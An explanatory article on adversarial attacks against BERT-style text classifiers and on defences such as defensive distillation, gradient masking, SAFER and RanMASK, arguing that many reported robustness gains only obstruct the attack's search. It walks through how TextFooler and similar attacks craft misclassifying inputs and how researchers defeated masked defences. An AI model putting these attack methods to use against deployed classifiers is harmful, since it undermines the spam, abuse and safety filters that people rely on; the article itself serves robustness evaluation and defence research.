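# Why adversarial defences for text classifiers often fail to hold: unstable gains and obstructed attacks

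## How text classifiers are attacked and defended

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of categories. Email services use them to catch spam, websites use them to find abusive comments, and researchers often test them on telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks. Many are versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers fine-tune by training it further on labelled examples of one task.

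These networks can misclassify texts that a human reader finds easy. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, while trying to keep its meaning, so that the classifier mislabels it. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical case in which a BERT classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but rates "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100% confidence.

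The many papers that propose defences usually report a large gain in accuracy under attack, which is the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack has tried to change each one. Many of these gains shrink or vanish when someone else changes the attack, the random seed or the rules of the test. Sometimes the defence only obstructed the attack's search and left the classifier's errors in place. In other cases the classifier did improve, but only against the synonyms or limits that its designers had tested. Distinguishing these cases requires a fairly exact understanding of what an attack does.

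### From logits to a label

A neural classifier finishes by computing one raw score for each category, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. With only two categories the formula reduces to

probability of "positive" = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = positive logit − negative logit.

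The classifier outputs whichever label has the higher logit, so the label depends only on the sign of the gap between the two logits. The probability also reflects the size of the gap, but it is less sensitive to changes when the gap is large. When the gap falls from 3.0 to 1.0, the probability drops by about 0.22, but when it falls from 8.0 to 6.0, the probability drops by only about 0.002.

If a classifier's positive logit for an invented review, "a truly great film", exceeds its negative logit by 3.0, the probability of "positive" is 0.953.

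### A greedy attack, step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, an attack that later papers on defences use repeatedly. It only needs to send texts to the classifier and read the scores it returns, so an attacker can use it without knowing the classifier's internals.

The attack first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn, runs the classifier on the shortened text and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. Deleting "great" leaves "a truly film", with a gap of 1.0 and a probability of 0.731, so "great" gets an importance of 0.953 − 0.731 = 0.222. Suppose that deleting "truly" lowers the probability less, and deleting "film" lowers it even less. If a deletion alone flips the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves the word up the list. The attack then removes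 stop words such as "a" and "the" from the list, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

For the top word, TextFooler gathers up to 50 candidate replacements using embeddings, the vectors of numbers by which a model represents words. Ordinary embeddings work badly for this because they place words that occur in similar contexts close together. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) points out that these include opposites such as "fast" and "slow". TextFooler therefore uses embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push related non-synonyms apart. It discards any candidate whose cosine similarity to the original word is below 0.7, any that is a different part of speech, and any that changes the sentence's meaning too much, as scored by a separate model.

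The attack tries each surviving candidate in the sentence. If any flip the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original, and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the original label's probability, if any do, and moves on to the next word. In the example, replacing "great" with "grand" lowers the probability most but leaves the label positive. The attack then moves on to "truly", and replacing it with "really" flips the label.

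| Text sent to the classifier | Logit gap | Probability of "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a truly great film | 3.0 | 0.953 | positive |
| a truly film (deletion, for ranking only) | 1.0 | 0.731 | positive |
| a truly grand film | 0.6 | 0.646 | positive |
| a really grand film | −0.2 | 0.450 | negative |

Computer scientists call this kind of search greedy because it takes the best step available at each point and never goes back. Once TextFooler has chosen "grand", it doesn't check whether another synonym, slightly worse alone, would have worked better beside "really". If it reaches the end of its list without changing the classifier's prediction, it returns nothing, and the evaluation counts the text as one the classifier got right.

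This simple procedure sharply reduces the accuracy of undefended models. On IMDb film reviews, Jin and colleagues cut the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing an average of 6.1% of the words. The accuracy of a smaller convolutional network, which reads short runs of neighbouring words, fell from 89.2% to zero.

### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ in how much of the classifier the attacker can see. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has access to everything, including the architecture, weights and gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the model's loss (its measure of error) changes as each number in the input changes. An attacker can use it to estimate how much replacing one word with another would raise the loss. To do this, the attacker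 subtracts the original word's embedding from the replacement's, multiplies each number in the result by the matching number in the gradient at that word, and adds up the products. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients needed to estimate the effect of every possible swap.

They are only estimates, however, because words are discrete and a swap jumps from one vector to another, often far away. Roth and colleagues note that the shortcut assumes that the loss is close to linear around the input and that the other words stay fixed. They doubt that either assumption usually holds, although attacks built on the shortcut tend to succeed anyway.

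A score-based attack, such as TextFooler, has no access to gradients but uses changes in the classifier's probabilities or logits as it sends different texts. A decision-based attack receives only the predicted label. For the first three texts in the table above, a label-only classifier would return "positive" each time, so a greedy attack would have no basis for ranking "great" above "film" or choosing "grand" over any other synonym. Attackers can still build adversarial examples against their own model and send them to the target. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) found in *TextBugger* that texts made against offline models fooled several commercial services.

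Papers often use "black-box" for both kinds of restricted access, but the difference between them matters a great deal for defences that alter the scores without changing the labels.

### Six attacks that recur

Morris and colleagues describe any attack on text as a combination of four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a way of changing the text, and a search method. Their software library, TextAttack, rebuilds 16 published attacks from these parts, and many of the attacks differ in only one or two.

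Besides TextFooler, five attacks come up repeatedly in work on defences. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) and *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) use BERT to propose the replacements. DeepWordBug, from *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), and TextBugger mainly misspell words.

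| Attack | What it changes | How it ranks words | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words, for neighbours in synonym-adjusted embeddings | Fall in score after deleting the word | Confidence scores |
| PWWS | Words, for synonyms from the WordNet dictionary; names, for other names of the same type | Fall in probability after blanking the word, combined with the fall its best substitute causes | Probabilities |
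| BAE | Replaces words, or inserts new ones beside them, from BERT's guesses for a masked position | Fall in probability after deleting the word | Probabilities |
| BERT-Attack | Words and word pieces, for BERT's predictions with the original word left visible | Fall in the correct label's logit after masking the word | Logits |
| TextBugger | Four kinds of character edit and one word swap | Gradients in the white-box version; in the other, sentences first and then words, by score | Gradients and scores, or scores alone |
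| DeepWordBug | Swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts characters | Change in output after blanking a word, or after cutting the text just before or after it | Output scores |

Misspellings work against word-based models because these models look each word up in a dictionary. A form such as "folish" is not in the dictionary, so the model substitutes a generic "unknown" vector and loses the word. BERT suggests replacement words that fit the sentence but can reverse its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "the food was good", where BERT may well suggest "bad" in place of "good". Their attack filters candidates with a sentence-similarity score, and BERT-Attack removes known antonyms when the task is sentiment classification.

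Filters don't catch every change in meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan mixed original reviews with attacked ones from three datasets and asked three annotators to judge the sentiment. The annotators gave the expected answer for 90 to 96% of the originals but only 79 to 83% of TextFooler's versions. Some of the texts that attack papers count as classifier mistakes therefore did change in meaning, or at least became unclear.

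### Three measurements

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested eleven defences under common conditions and reported three quantities besides ordinary accuracy on unaltered ("clean") texts:

- accuracy under attack = texts still classified correctly after the attack ÷ all test texts
- attack success rate = texts whose label the attack flipped ÷ texts attacked
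- query count = total queries sent to the classifier ÷ texts attacked

Most evaluations attack only the texts that the classifier got right before the attack, since the others are already wrong, so success rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ clean accuracy). In the benchmark, an undefended BERT on news articles had 94.5% clean accuracy and 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler, which gives a success rate of 79.8%. The published rate is 79.6%. Dividing by all test texts would have given 75.4%, so the benchmark seems to follow the usual convention, even though its written definition refers only to texts "attempted".

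To attack "a truly great film", TextFooler sends the original once, then four versions with one word deleted from each, then up to 50 candidates for "great" and up to 50 for "truly", for a total of at most 105 queries. Real reviews take more. For IMDb texts averaging 215 words, Jin and colleagues needed 1,134 queries on average against BERT. The benchmark treats a higher count as a sign of a sturdier model, which is reasonable when the attack gets useful feedback from the model. But a search that gets no useful feedback also uses up its queries, and the count doesn't show which case occurred.

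### How defenders respond

Most defences start from adversarial training, that is, training on inputs altered so as to raise the model's loss. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, as Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, set it out, looks for weights that make the loss small even on the worst allowed version of each text:

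min over θ of E [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here x is a training text, y is its correct label, A(x) is the set of altered texts that the attacker may use, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is hard to compute because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Nobody can search them all at every training step, so practical methods use substitutes that take less computation.

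*Adversarial data augmentation* runs an attack such as TextFooler on a trained model and adds the resulting texts, correctly labelled, to the training set. *Embedding-space adversarial training*, which includes PGD and FreeLB, changes the word vectors instead of the words, shifting them by a small bounded amount in whichever direction raises the loss. *Region-based training* limits those shifts to the space spanned by a word's synonyms. *Interval bound propagation* calculates, layer by layer, the range of outputs that any allowed change could produce. It can therefore provide a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change will alter the prediction for a given text. *Randomised smoothing* classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the results, which can also yield certificates. *Detection* aims to identify adversarial texts before they reach the classifier. Xu and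 colleagues count *gradient masking*, which makes the gradients useless to an attacker, as a separate type of defence.

A small experiment by Morris and colleagues gives some idea of what to expect from augmentation. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, on 3,000 short film-review sentences. Its accuracy was 77.30% on clean text and 2.23% under TextFooler. Training on TextFooler's examples raised accuracy under TextFooler to 29.63% but lowered clean accuracy to 61.85%. Training on DeepWordBug's misspellings for 75 passes through the data raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 23.46% to 44.74%, but the same model's accuracy under TextFooler was only 13.42%.

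### A failed search proves little

All of these figures except certificates depend on an attack's search for adversarial examples. A defender wants to know the worst-case accuracy, which is the share of test texts for which the classifier labels every member of A(x) correctly. An attack checks only some of those members, so it can miss texts that fool the classifier. Accuracy under any given attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a better search can only lower it. The share of test texts that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound.

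An attack leaves many possible versions of even a very short text untested. If "truly", "great" and "film" each have 50 candidate replacements and can also stay unchanged, there are 51³ = 132,651 possible versions. TextFooler would test at most 155 texts, including the original and the deletions.

Ren and colleagues incidentally measured how much the search method alone can affect accuracy under attack. They attacked one convolutional network, which had 86.55% clean accuracy on IMDb reviews, using four baseline methods that all drew replacements from WordNet. Random replacement left 45.36% accuracy, and choosing swaps by gradient estimate left 37.43%. Working through the text in reading order and measuring each swap's actual effect on the predicted probability left 10.00%, and taking the most influential words first left 9.64%. Testing with the gradient method alone would have given an accuracy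 nearly four times that left by the reading-order search, even though the gradient method was the only one with white-box access. Their own method, PWWS, left 5.50%, but it also swaps names, so it had slightly more changes to choose from.

The bound holds only if the attack stays inside the allowed set. An attack that swaps names where the rules permit only synonyms, or that turns a good review into a bad one, can push measured accuracy below the true worst case. Comparisons between attacks with different allowed sets need the same caution. The LSTM above kept 64.57% accuracy under HotFlip, a gradient-based attack, and 2.23% under TextFooler, but the two attacks also use different replacements and constraints.

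A defence can look effective, even unintentionally, because the usual searches fail to find adversarial examples that still exist. Raina and colleagues describe models where this happens. Even rounding can cause it. In the film review example, suppose the operator of the classifier rounds every reported probability to the nearest whole number. "A truly great film", "a truly film" and "a truly grand film" then all score 1. TextFooler keeps a replacement only if it lowers the score, so unless a single swap flips the label, it keeps none and gives up without ever trying two replacements together. The evaluation records the review as correctly classified under attack, although the classifier still labels "a really grand film" negative.

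## Defensive distillation and hidden gradients

Researchers learned from work on images to distrust such gains. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed a defence that stopped a strong attack almost completely and reduced accuracy very little. Within a year, two other researchers defeated it by slightly changing the attack.

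### Training on softened labels

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a small one. It relies on a temperature, T, by which the softmax function divides every logit:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i. Setting T to 1 gives the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together, and temperatures below 1 push them towards 0 and 1.

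Defensive distillation keeps both networks the same size and has four steps:

1. Train a network on ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run it on the training data at that temperature and record its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

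Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to produce a smoother classifier, whose output would change little when its input changed slightly. They also showed mathematically that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the gradients of the output. They supposed the weights would keep this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

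Their experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The attack used gradients to choose which parts of an image to alter, up to a limit of 112 values, and tried to make the network assign each of 100 images to each of the nine wrong classes. Distillation at a temperature of 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 1.4 points at every temperature tested. The gradients had almost disappeared, with an average size below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the undistilled network.

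### How the attack recovered

The mathematical argument held the logits fixed, but training changes them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained that a network trained with its logits divided by T learns to make them about T times larger. At a temperature of 100, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. When the temperature returns to 1, these large logits are no longer divided, and the network becomes extremely confident.

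The film review from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose that the first network, at its training temperature, gives "a truly great film" a 0.953 probability of being positive. An ordinary network needs a logit gap of 3.0 to produce that figure, but a network training at a temperature of 20 needs a gap of 60. With two categories and the usual loss, the gradient at each word is

gradient of the loss = −(probability of the wrong label) × (gradient of the logit gap)

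The gap's own gradient grows about T times, but the probability of the wrong label shrinks far faster.

| Network | Gap for "a truly great film" | Probability of "negative" at temperature 1 | Gap for "a really grand film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.0 | 0.047 | −0.2 |
| Distilled at 20 | 60 | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ | −4 |
| Distilled at 100 | 300 | 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ | −20 |

Computers usually store these values as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent a positive value much below 10⁻⁴⁵. The gradient in the last row therefore becomes exactly zero, and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. Distillation removes the gradient in this idealised case, but all three networks still wrongly label "a really grand film" negative.

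Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack mainly by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient, which an attacker with access to the model can easily do. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The repaired attack made the distilled network assign 96.4% of MNIST images to a chosen wrong class, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, although they caution that they had tuned it for distilled ones.

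A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented three stronger attacks that worked on the logits directly. All three succeeded on every image tested against distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They needed somewhat larger changes than on undistilled networks. For randomly chosen target classes, the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered image rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But on MNIST this distance had almost no correlation with the distillation temperature (−0.05), whereas the success of the older attack fell rapidly as the temperature rose. Raising the temperature had therefore hindered the older attack without making the classifier much harder to fool.

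Papernot and colleagues had written that it was unclear how knowing about the defence would help an attacker. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped a faster gradient attack. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a revised one.

### Gradient masking

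*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot and several of the same colleagues, named the wider problem gradient masking, in which the useful gradients disappear but the adversarial examples remain. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, has no usable gradient, yet people can fool it with examples made against a smoothed version of it.

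The researchers worked around the missing gradients by training a substitute. They sent inputs to the target, recorded its labels, trained their own network to imitate it and attacked that network. They tested distilled MNIST models with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The method failed when they ran it directly on the target, but adversarial examples from the substitute fooled the target at every distillation temperature they tried.

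The same comparison distinguished two versions of adversarial training. When a model trained on perturbations of size 0.15 was attacked with perturbations of size 0.3, the direct attack succeeded 10.12% of the time and the substitute attack 38.54%. An attacker who can read the model's own gradients should do better than one working from an imitation, so this result suggests that the gradients were misleading. Training on perturbations of size 0.3 made the model much harder to fool by either route, with success rates of 0.91% for the direct attack and 1.31% for the substitute attack.

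Masking can happen by accident. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found it in models trained with label smoothing, a common technique that sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1.

### Nine defences from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) checked how common the problem was among nine defences for image classifiers from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. The papers proposing these defences claimed that they withstood white-box attacks, but offered no formal proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, a term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits that the original papers had set.

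| Method | What it does | Gradient problem | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs at unusual distances from their neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off parts of the network | Stochastic | 0% |
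| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards ones that a generator rates as likelier | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from a generator | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on perturbed images | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on images perturbed to fool an earlier model | None found | 15% |

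The datasets and attack limits vary, so the methods cannot be ranked by the last column. Some papers also combined their method with adversarial training, but these figures exclude those results. The local intrinsic dimensionality method was intended as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the output of a step in the calculation jumps or because rounding errors corrupt it. Thermometer encoding with ten levels, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, and a small change to the pixel usually leaves those digits unchanged. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence normally to get the prediction, but replaced it with a smooth function with similar outputs when calculating gradients. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had kept 80% accuracy under its designers' own attack but only 30% under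 this one, which was worse than adversarial training alone.

A comparable text defence might run a spelling corrector before the classifier. The corrector's output jumps from one word to another, so no gradient reaches the individual letters. An attacker could calculate gradients as if the corrector left the text unchanged, which is nearly true for most words. But the corrector may also repair some of the attacker's misspellings, so the missing gradient alone doesn't show that its benefit isn't real.

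**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices at prediction time. A gradient computed for one random draw may not be useful for the next, so Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over many draws. Random resizing had kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack. The designers had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible, but averaging reduced accuracy to zero. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) describes a text counterpart that combines random noise with masking of influential words.

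**Vanishing or exploding gradients** usually occur when a defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next step. An attacker who works backwards through the whole chain multiplies many numbers together, and the product can become too small or too large to use. PixelDefend described this kind of attack as impractical and reported 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 9% by replacing the chain with a simple approximation when calculating gradients. A text equivalent would be a language model that rewrites a review several times before the classifier reads it. Each rewrite also chooses discrete words, so the gradients would shatter as well.

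Defensive distillation only partly fits this scheme. Its gradients vanish, but the cause is oversized logits rather than a long chain of calculations.

### The first test on text

In *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019) were the first to try distillation on text classifiers. One of their two datasets contained news articles in four categories (world, entertainment, sports and business), with 16,000 for training and 1,600 for testing. The other contained Amazon film reviews labelled good or bad, with 4,000 for training and 400 for testing.

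Their classifier represented each word by a pretrained embedding of 300 numbers. A single convolutional layer read runs of three, four and five words. They trained one version normally and others with distillation at temperatures of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Unlike the original method, theirs also used the ordinary labels, which made up 10% of the loss.

They adapted an attack by Samanta and Mehta that goes through words in descending order of loss gradient size. If the word is an adverb, the attack deletes it. Otherwise it draws a candidate from a pool of WordNet synonyms, common misspellings and words that occur in only one category of the training data. If the candidate is an adverb and the current word is an adjective, the attack inserts the candidate. Otherwise it replaces the current word with the candidate.

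| Distillation temperature | Clean accuracy (news / films) | Attack success rate (news / films) | Mean number of changes (news / films) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 75.9% / 88.5% | 98.2% / 98.4% | 3.52 / 14.76 |
| 10 | 73.3% / 79.8% | 97.6% / 96.1% | 4.47 / 19.29 |
| 20 | 72.8% / 82.5% | 98.1% / 96.6% | 4.18 / 18.39 |
| 30 | 73.9% / 79.5% | 97.2% / 97.4% | 4.13 / 18.47 |
| 40 | 74.4% / 78.0% | 97.8% / 96.6% | 3.94 / 17.31 |

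Distillation lowered the attack's success rate by at most 2.3 points, while clean accuracy on film reviews fell by 6.0 to 10.5 points, so the loss outweighed the gain. The attack needed more changes on average, but much of that increase came from a few difficult texts. The median stayed at 2 for news and rose from 3 to 4 for film reviews, and the most common number of changes was always 1.

Soll and colleagues also tested other networks on adversarial examples made against the undistilled network. Distilled networks misclassified 32.3 to 33.7% of the news examples, compared with 36.9% for newly trained undistilled networks. For film reviews, the range was 19.9 to 25.3%, compared with 25.0%. Distillation slightly reduced this transfer in most cases but did not prevent it.

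The attack was free to change a text's meaning. In one news report it changed the label from sports to world by inserting the name of the oil company Yukos, so that a basketball player missed six minutes "because of a Yukos bloody nose". In a film review it replaced "is" with "excels". An attack restricted to real synonyms would probably succeed less often, and distillation could give a modest gain against such an attack that these results don't show. The results do rule out anything like the protection that distillation had seemed to give image classifiers.

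### How far the text result reaches

Soll and colleagues suggest that gradient masking works against attacks that add the gradient to the input, as many image attacks do. Their attack used the gradient only to decide which words to change first. They cautiously infer that other defences based on gradient masking might also fail for text.

The arithmetic supports part of this explanation. In the two-category formula above, extreme confidence multiplies the gradient at every word by the same tiny number. If the gradient at "great" was three times as large as the gradient at "film", it stays three times as large, so the ranking doesn't change. But once the computer rounds both gradients to zero, there is no ranking left. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient, not its size, but Carlini and Wagner found that it failed on distilled networks because the gradients were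 almost always exactly zero. It still failed after they divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

The text attack may therefore have succeeded because the gradients never reached zero at temperatures of 10 to 40. Soll and colleagues did not report the size of the gradients, so we can't tell how much masking took place. Among the distilled networks, the average number of changes was highest at a temperature of 10 and lowest at 40. If masking had caused the extra difficulty, we would expect the opposite.

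It's also possible that the ranking barely mattered. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues described earlier, a search that measured the effect of each swap did almost as well when it tried words in reading order as when it tried the most influential words first.

The inference is therefore reasonable for attacks that need gradients only to rank words, and even more so for attacks such as TextFooler that never use them. It doesn't extend to defences that also flatten the scores. Carlini and Wagner found that, at a temperature of 100, most of the probabilities for the wrong classes rounded to zero along with the gradients. If distillation multiplied every gap in the film review example by 100, TextFooler would get stuck as it did with the rounded scores in the previous section, although an attack that read the logits would not. Soll and colleagues did not test an attack that ranks words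 by probability. Raina and colleagues later found text classifiers whose extreme confidence hid the signal that such attacks need.

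## Majority voting over altered copies of a text

Deciding by vote can also make a classifier's scores flat. Two defences for text, SAFER and RanMASK, classify many randomly altered copies of each input and return the most common label. Both appeared to withstand TextFooler far better than an ordinary classifier, but much of the improvement vanished when researchers combined the results from the copies differently.

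### Swapping and masking words

Both methods are forms of randomised smoothing, which researchers had mainly used on images. An adversarial example often depends on a few carefully chosen words, so random changes to the text may undo it.

For each word in the vocabulary, *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) prepares a list of up to 100 others connected to it by a chain of synonyms, favouring those with the closest embeddings. To classify a text, SAFER makes many copies, replacing every word in each copy with a random entry from that word's list. "A truly great film" might become "a really fine film" in one copy and "a truly good movie" in the next. The underlying classifier labels each copy, and SAFER returns the most common label. Ye and colleagues also train the underlying classifier on texts altered in the same way.

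*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RanMASK, which instead replaces a fixed share of the words, chosen at random, with the blank marker that BERT learned to fill in during its original training. The method needs no list of synonyms, so it applies to misspellings as well as word swaps.

The share of hidden words makes a large difference. The texts in AG News, a collection of news reports in four categories, average 43 words. At 90% masking, a copy of a 43-word report keeps only four words. If an attacker has changed five words, about 60% of the copies contain none of the changes, and no copy contains all five. At 5% masking, each copy loses only two words and 78% of the copies still contain all five changes, so masking at that rate can do little to break up an attack.

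RanMASK and SAFER are slow because they run the classifier once for each altered copy of a text. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) timed BERT on the IMDb test set at 75 seconds without a defence, 1,752 with RanMASK and 1,772 with SAFER.

### Counting votes or averaging logits

*Majority voting* and *logit averaging* are two common ways to combine the results for 100 copies into one answer. Majority voting counts how many copies received each label and reports the shares as probabilities. Logit averaging takes the mean of each category's logits over all the copies, then applies softmax. A barely positive copy counts as much as a strongly positive one in a vote, but not in an average.

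The film review from the earlier sections illustrates how this affects an attack. Suppose the logit gaps of the 100 copies are spread evenly within 0.4 of their average, and the averages equal the gaps in the original example.

| Text sent to the classifier | Average logit gap | Probability of "positive" from averaged logits | Votes for "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a truly great film | 3.0 | 0.953 | 100 of 100 |
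| a truly film (deletion, for ranking only) | 1.0 | 0.731 | 100 of 100 |
| a truly grand film | 0.6 | 0.646 | 100 of 100 |
| a really grand film | −0.2 | 0.450 | 25 of 100 |

With averaged logits, TextFooler reaches "a really grand film" exactly as it did against the undefended classifier.

When the score is the share of votes, deleting any word leaves it at 1.00. Replacing "great" with "grand" removes four-fifths of the logit gap but doesn't change any votes. TextFooler therefore stops searching, as it did with the rounded scores, even though "a really grand film" still gets the wrong label, by 75 votes to 25. Zeng and colleagues expect an attack that changes several words at once to lower SAFER's accuracy substantially, but they report no figures for such an attack.

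They did measure how one-sided the votes are, using entropy, which is zero when every copy gets the same label and rises as the votes spread out. On 1,000 AG News texts, at the start of TextFooler's attack, SAFER's average entropy was 0.006. A single dissenting vote out of 100 gives an entropy of 0.056 (using natural logarithms), so if SAFER used 100 copies, at least 89% of the texts must have had unanimous votes. RanMASK's average was 0.025 at 5% masking and 0.587 at 90%, which is about the entropy of an 85, 5, 5 and 5 split among the four categories. An attacker can therefore often see the votes change in the heavily masked version.

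### How much of the gain survives

If voting mainly hides the signal, switching to averaged logits should hurt the lightly altered versions most. Li and colleagues compared the two rules in their benchmark on AG News, using BERT as the classifier. Undefended BERT kept 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler. The last column shows the gain over that figure with averaging, divided by the gain with voting.

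| Defence | Accuracy under TextFooler, voting | Accuracy under TextFooler, averaged logits | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6% | 31.8% | 21% |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 68.6% | 21.5% | 5% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 47.9% | 37.9% | 65% |

When RanMASK averages logits instead of taking a majority vote, its gain at 5% masking falls from 49.5 points to 2.4. The change also reverses the ranking of light and heavy masking. Light masking looks 20.7 points better under voting but is 16.4 points worse with averaged logits.

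These rows may mix results from two experiments. The voting scores for SAFER and for RanMASK at 5% also appear in the RanMASK article, and the attack success rates match to the decimal. That article shares three authors with the benchmark. In it, undefended BERT kept only 5.6% accuracy, and SAFER used the same synonym table as the attacker, which the benchmark's rules forbid. If Li and colleagues reused the scores from that article, the surviving shares in the table are only rough estimates.

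The RanMASK article gives a cleaner comparison because it measured both rules under its own conditions. When averaged logits replaced majority voting, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler fell from 78.6% to 26.1%. RanMASK's fell from 68.6% to 13.2% at 5% masking, but only from 51.9% to 47.3% at 90% masking, where it kept 90% of its gain. The two lightly altered versions, SAFER and RanMASK at 5% masking, again lost most of their gain, keeping 28% and 12%. Both also lost far more than the heavily masked version under BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug.

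Majority voting can mislead anyone who tunes a defence by its accuracy under attack. When Zeng and colleagues used voting and raised the masking rate from 5% to 30%, accuracy under attack fell steeply, then climbed again as they masked more. When they averaged logits instead, it generally rose with the masking rate and was highest at 90%. They attribute the early drop under voting to copies being so alike at 5% masking that they nearly always vote together, whereas a little more masking produces enough disagreement to guide the attack.

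Voting doesn't always give higher measured accuracy than averaging logits. On IMDb reviews, with 30% masking and RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT), RanMASK kept 18.0% accuracy under TextFooler with voting and 23.5% with averaged logits, compared with 0.5% for the undefended model. One possible reason is that the reviews are about six times as long as the news reports, so the attack has many more chances to find a word that changes some votes.

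### The certificates belong to the vote

Both groups recommend averaging logits in research that aims to prove a defence effective, though they still expect voting to help classifiers in actual use. A defender of voting could object that averaging changes the classifier being tested. The formal guarantees of both methods concern the share of copies that receive each label, which both papers estimate in practice by counting. These guarantees apply to a classifier that returns the label with the largest share, not to one that averages logits.

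Majority voting and averaging can give the same text different labels. If 60 copies have a logit gap of 0.5 and 40 have a gap of −2, the majority vote is positive, but the average gap is −0.5, so averaging gives a negative label. An attack that changes the label under averaging may therefore leave the majority vote unchanged.

SAFER's certificate covers only swaps within a synonym table fixed in advance. RanMASK's covers any change to a limited number of words. For a text of *h* words, of which each copy keeps *k*, it holds against changes to *d* words if

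p − βΔ > 0.5, where Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

Here p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that get the correct label, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Δ is therefore the chance that a copy contains at least one changed word. β is the share of correct labels among copies of the original text that keep at least one of the positions the attacker will change. Zeng and colleagues found that β was close to p in their tests and used p instead.

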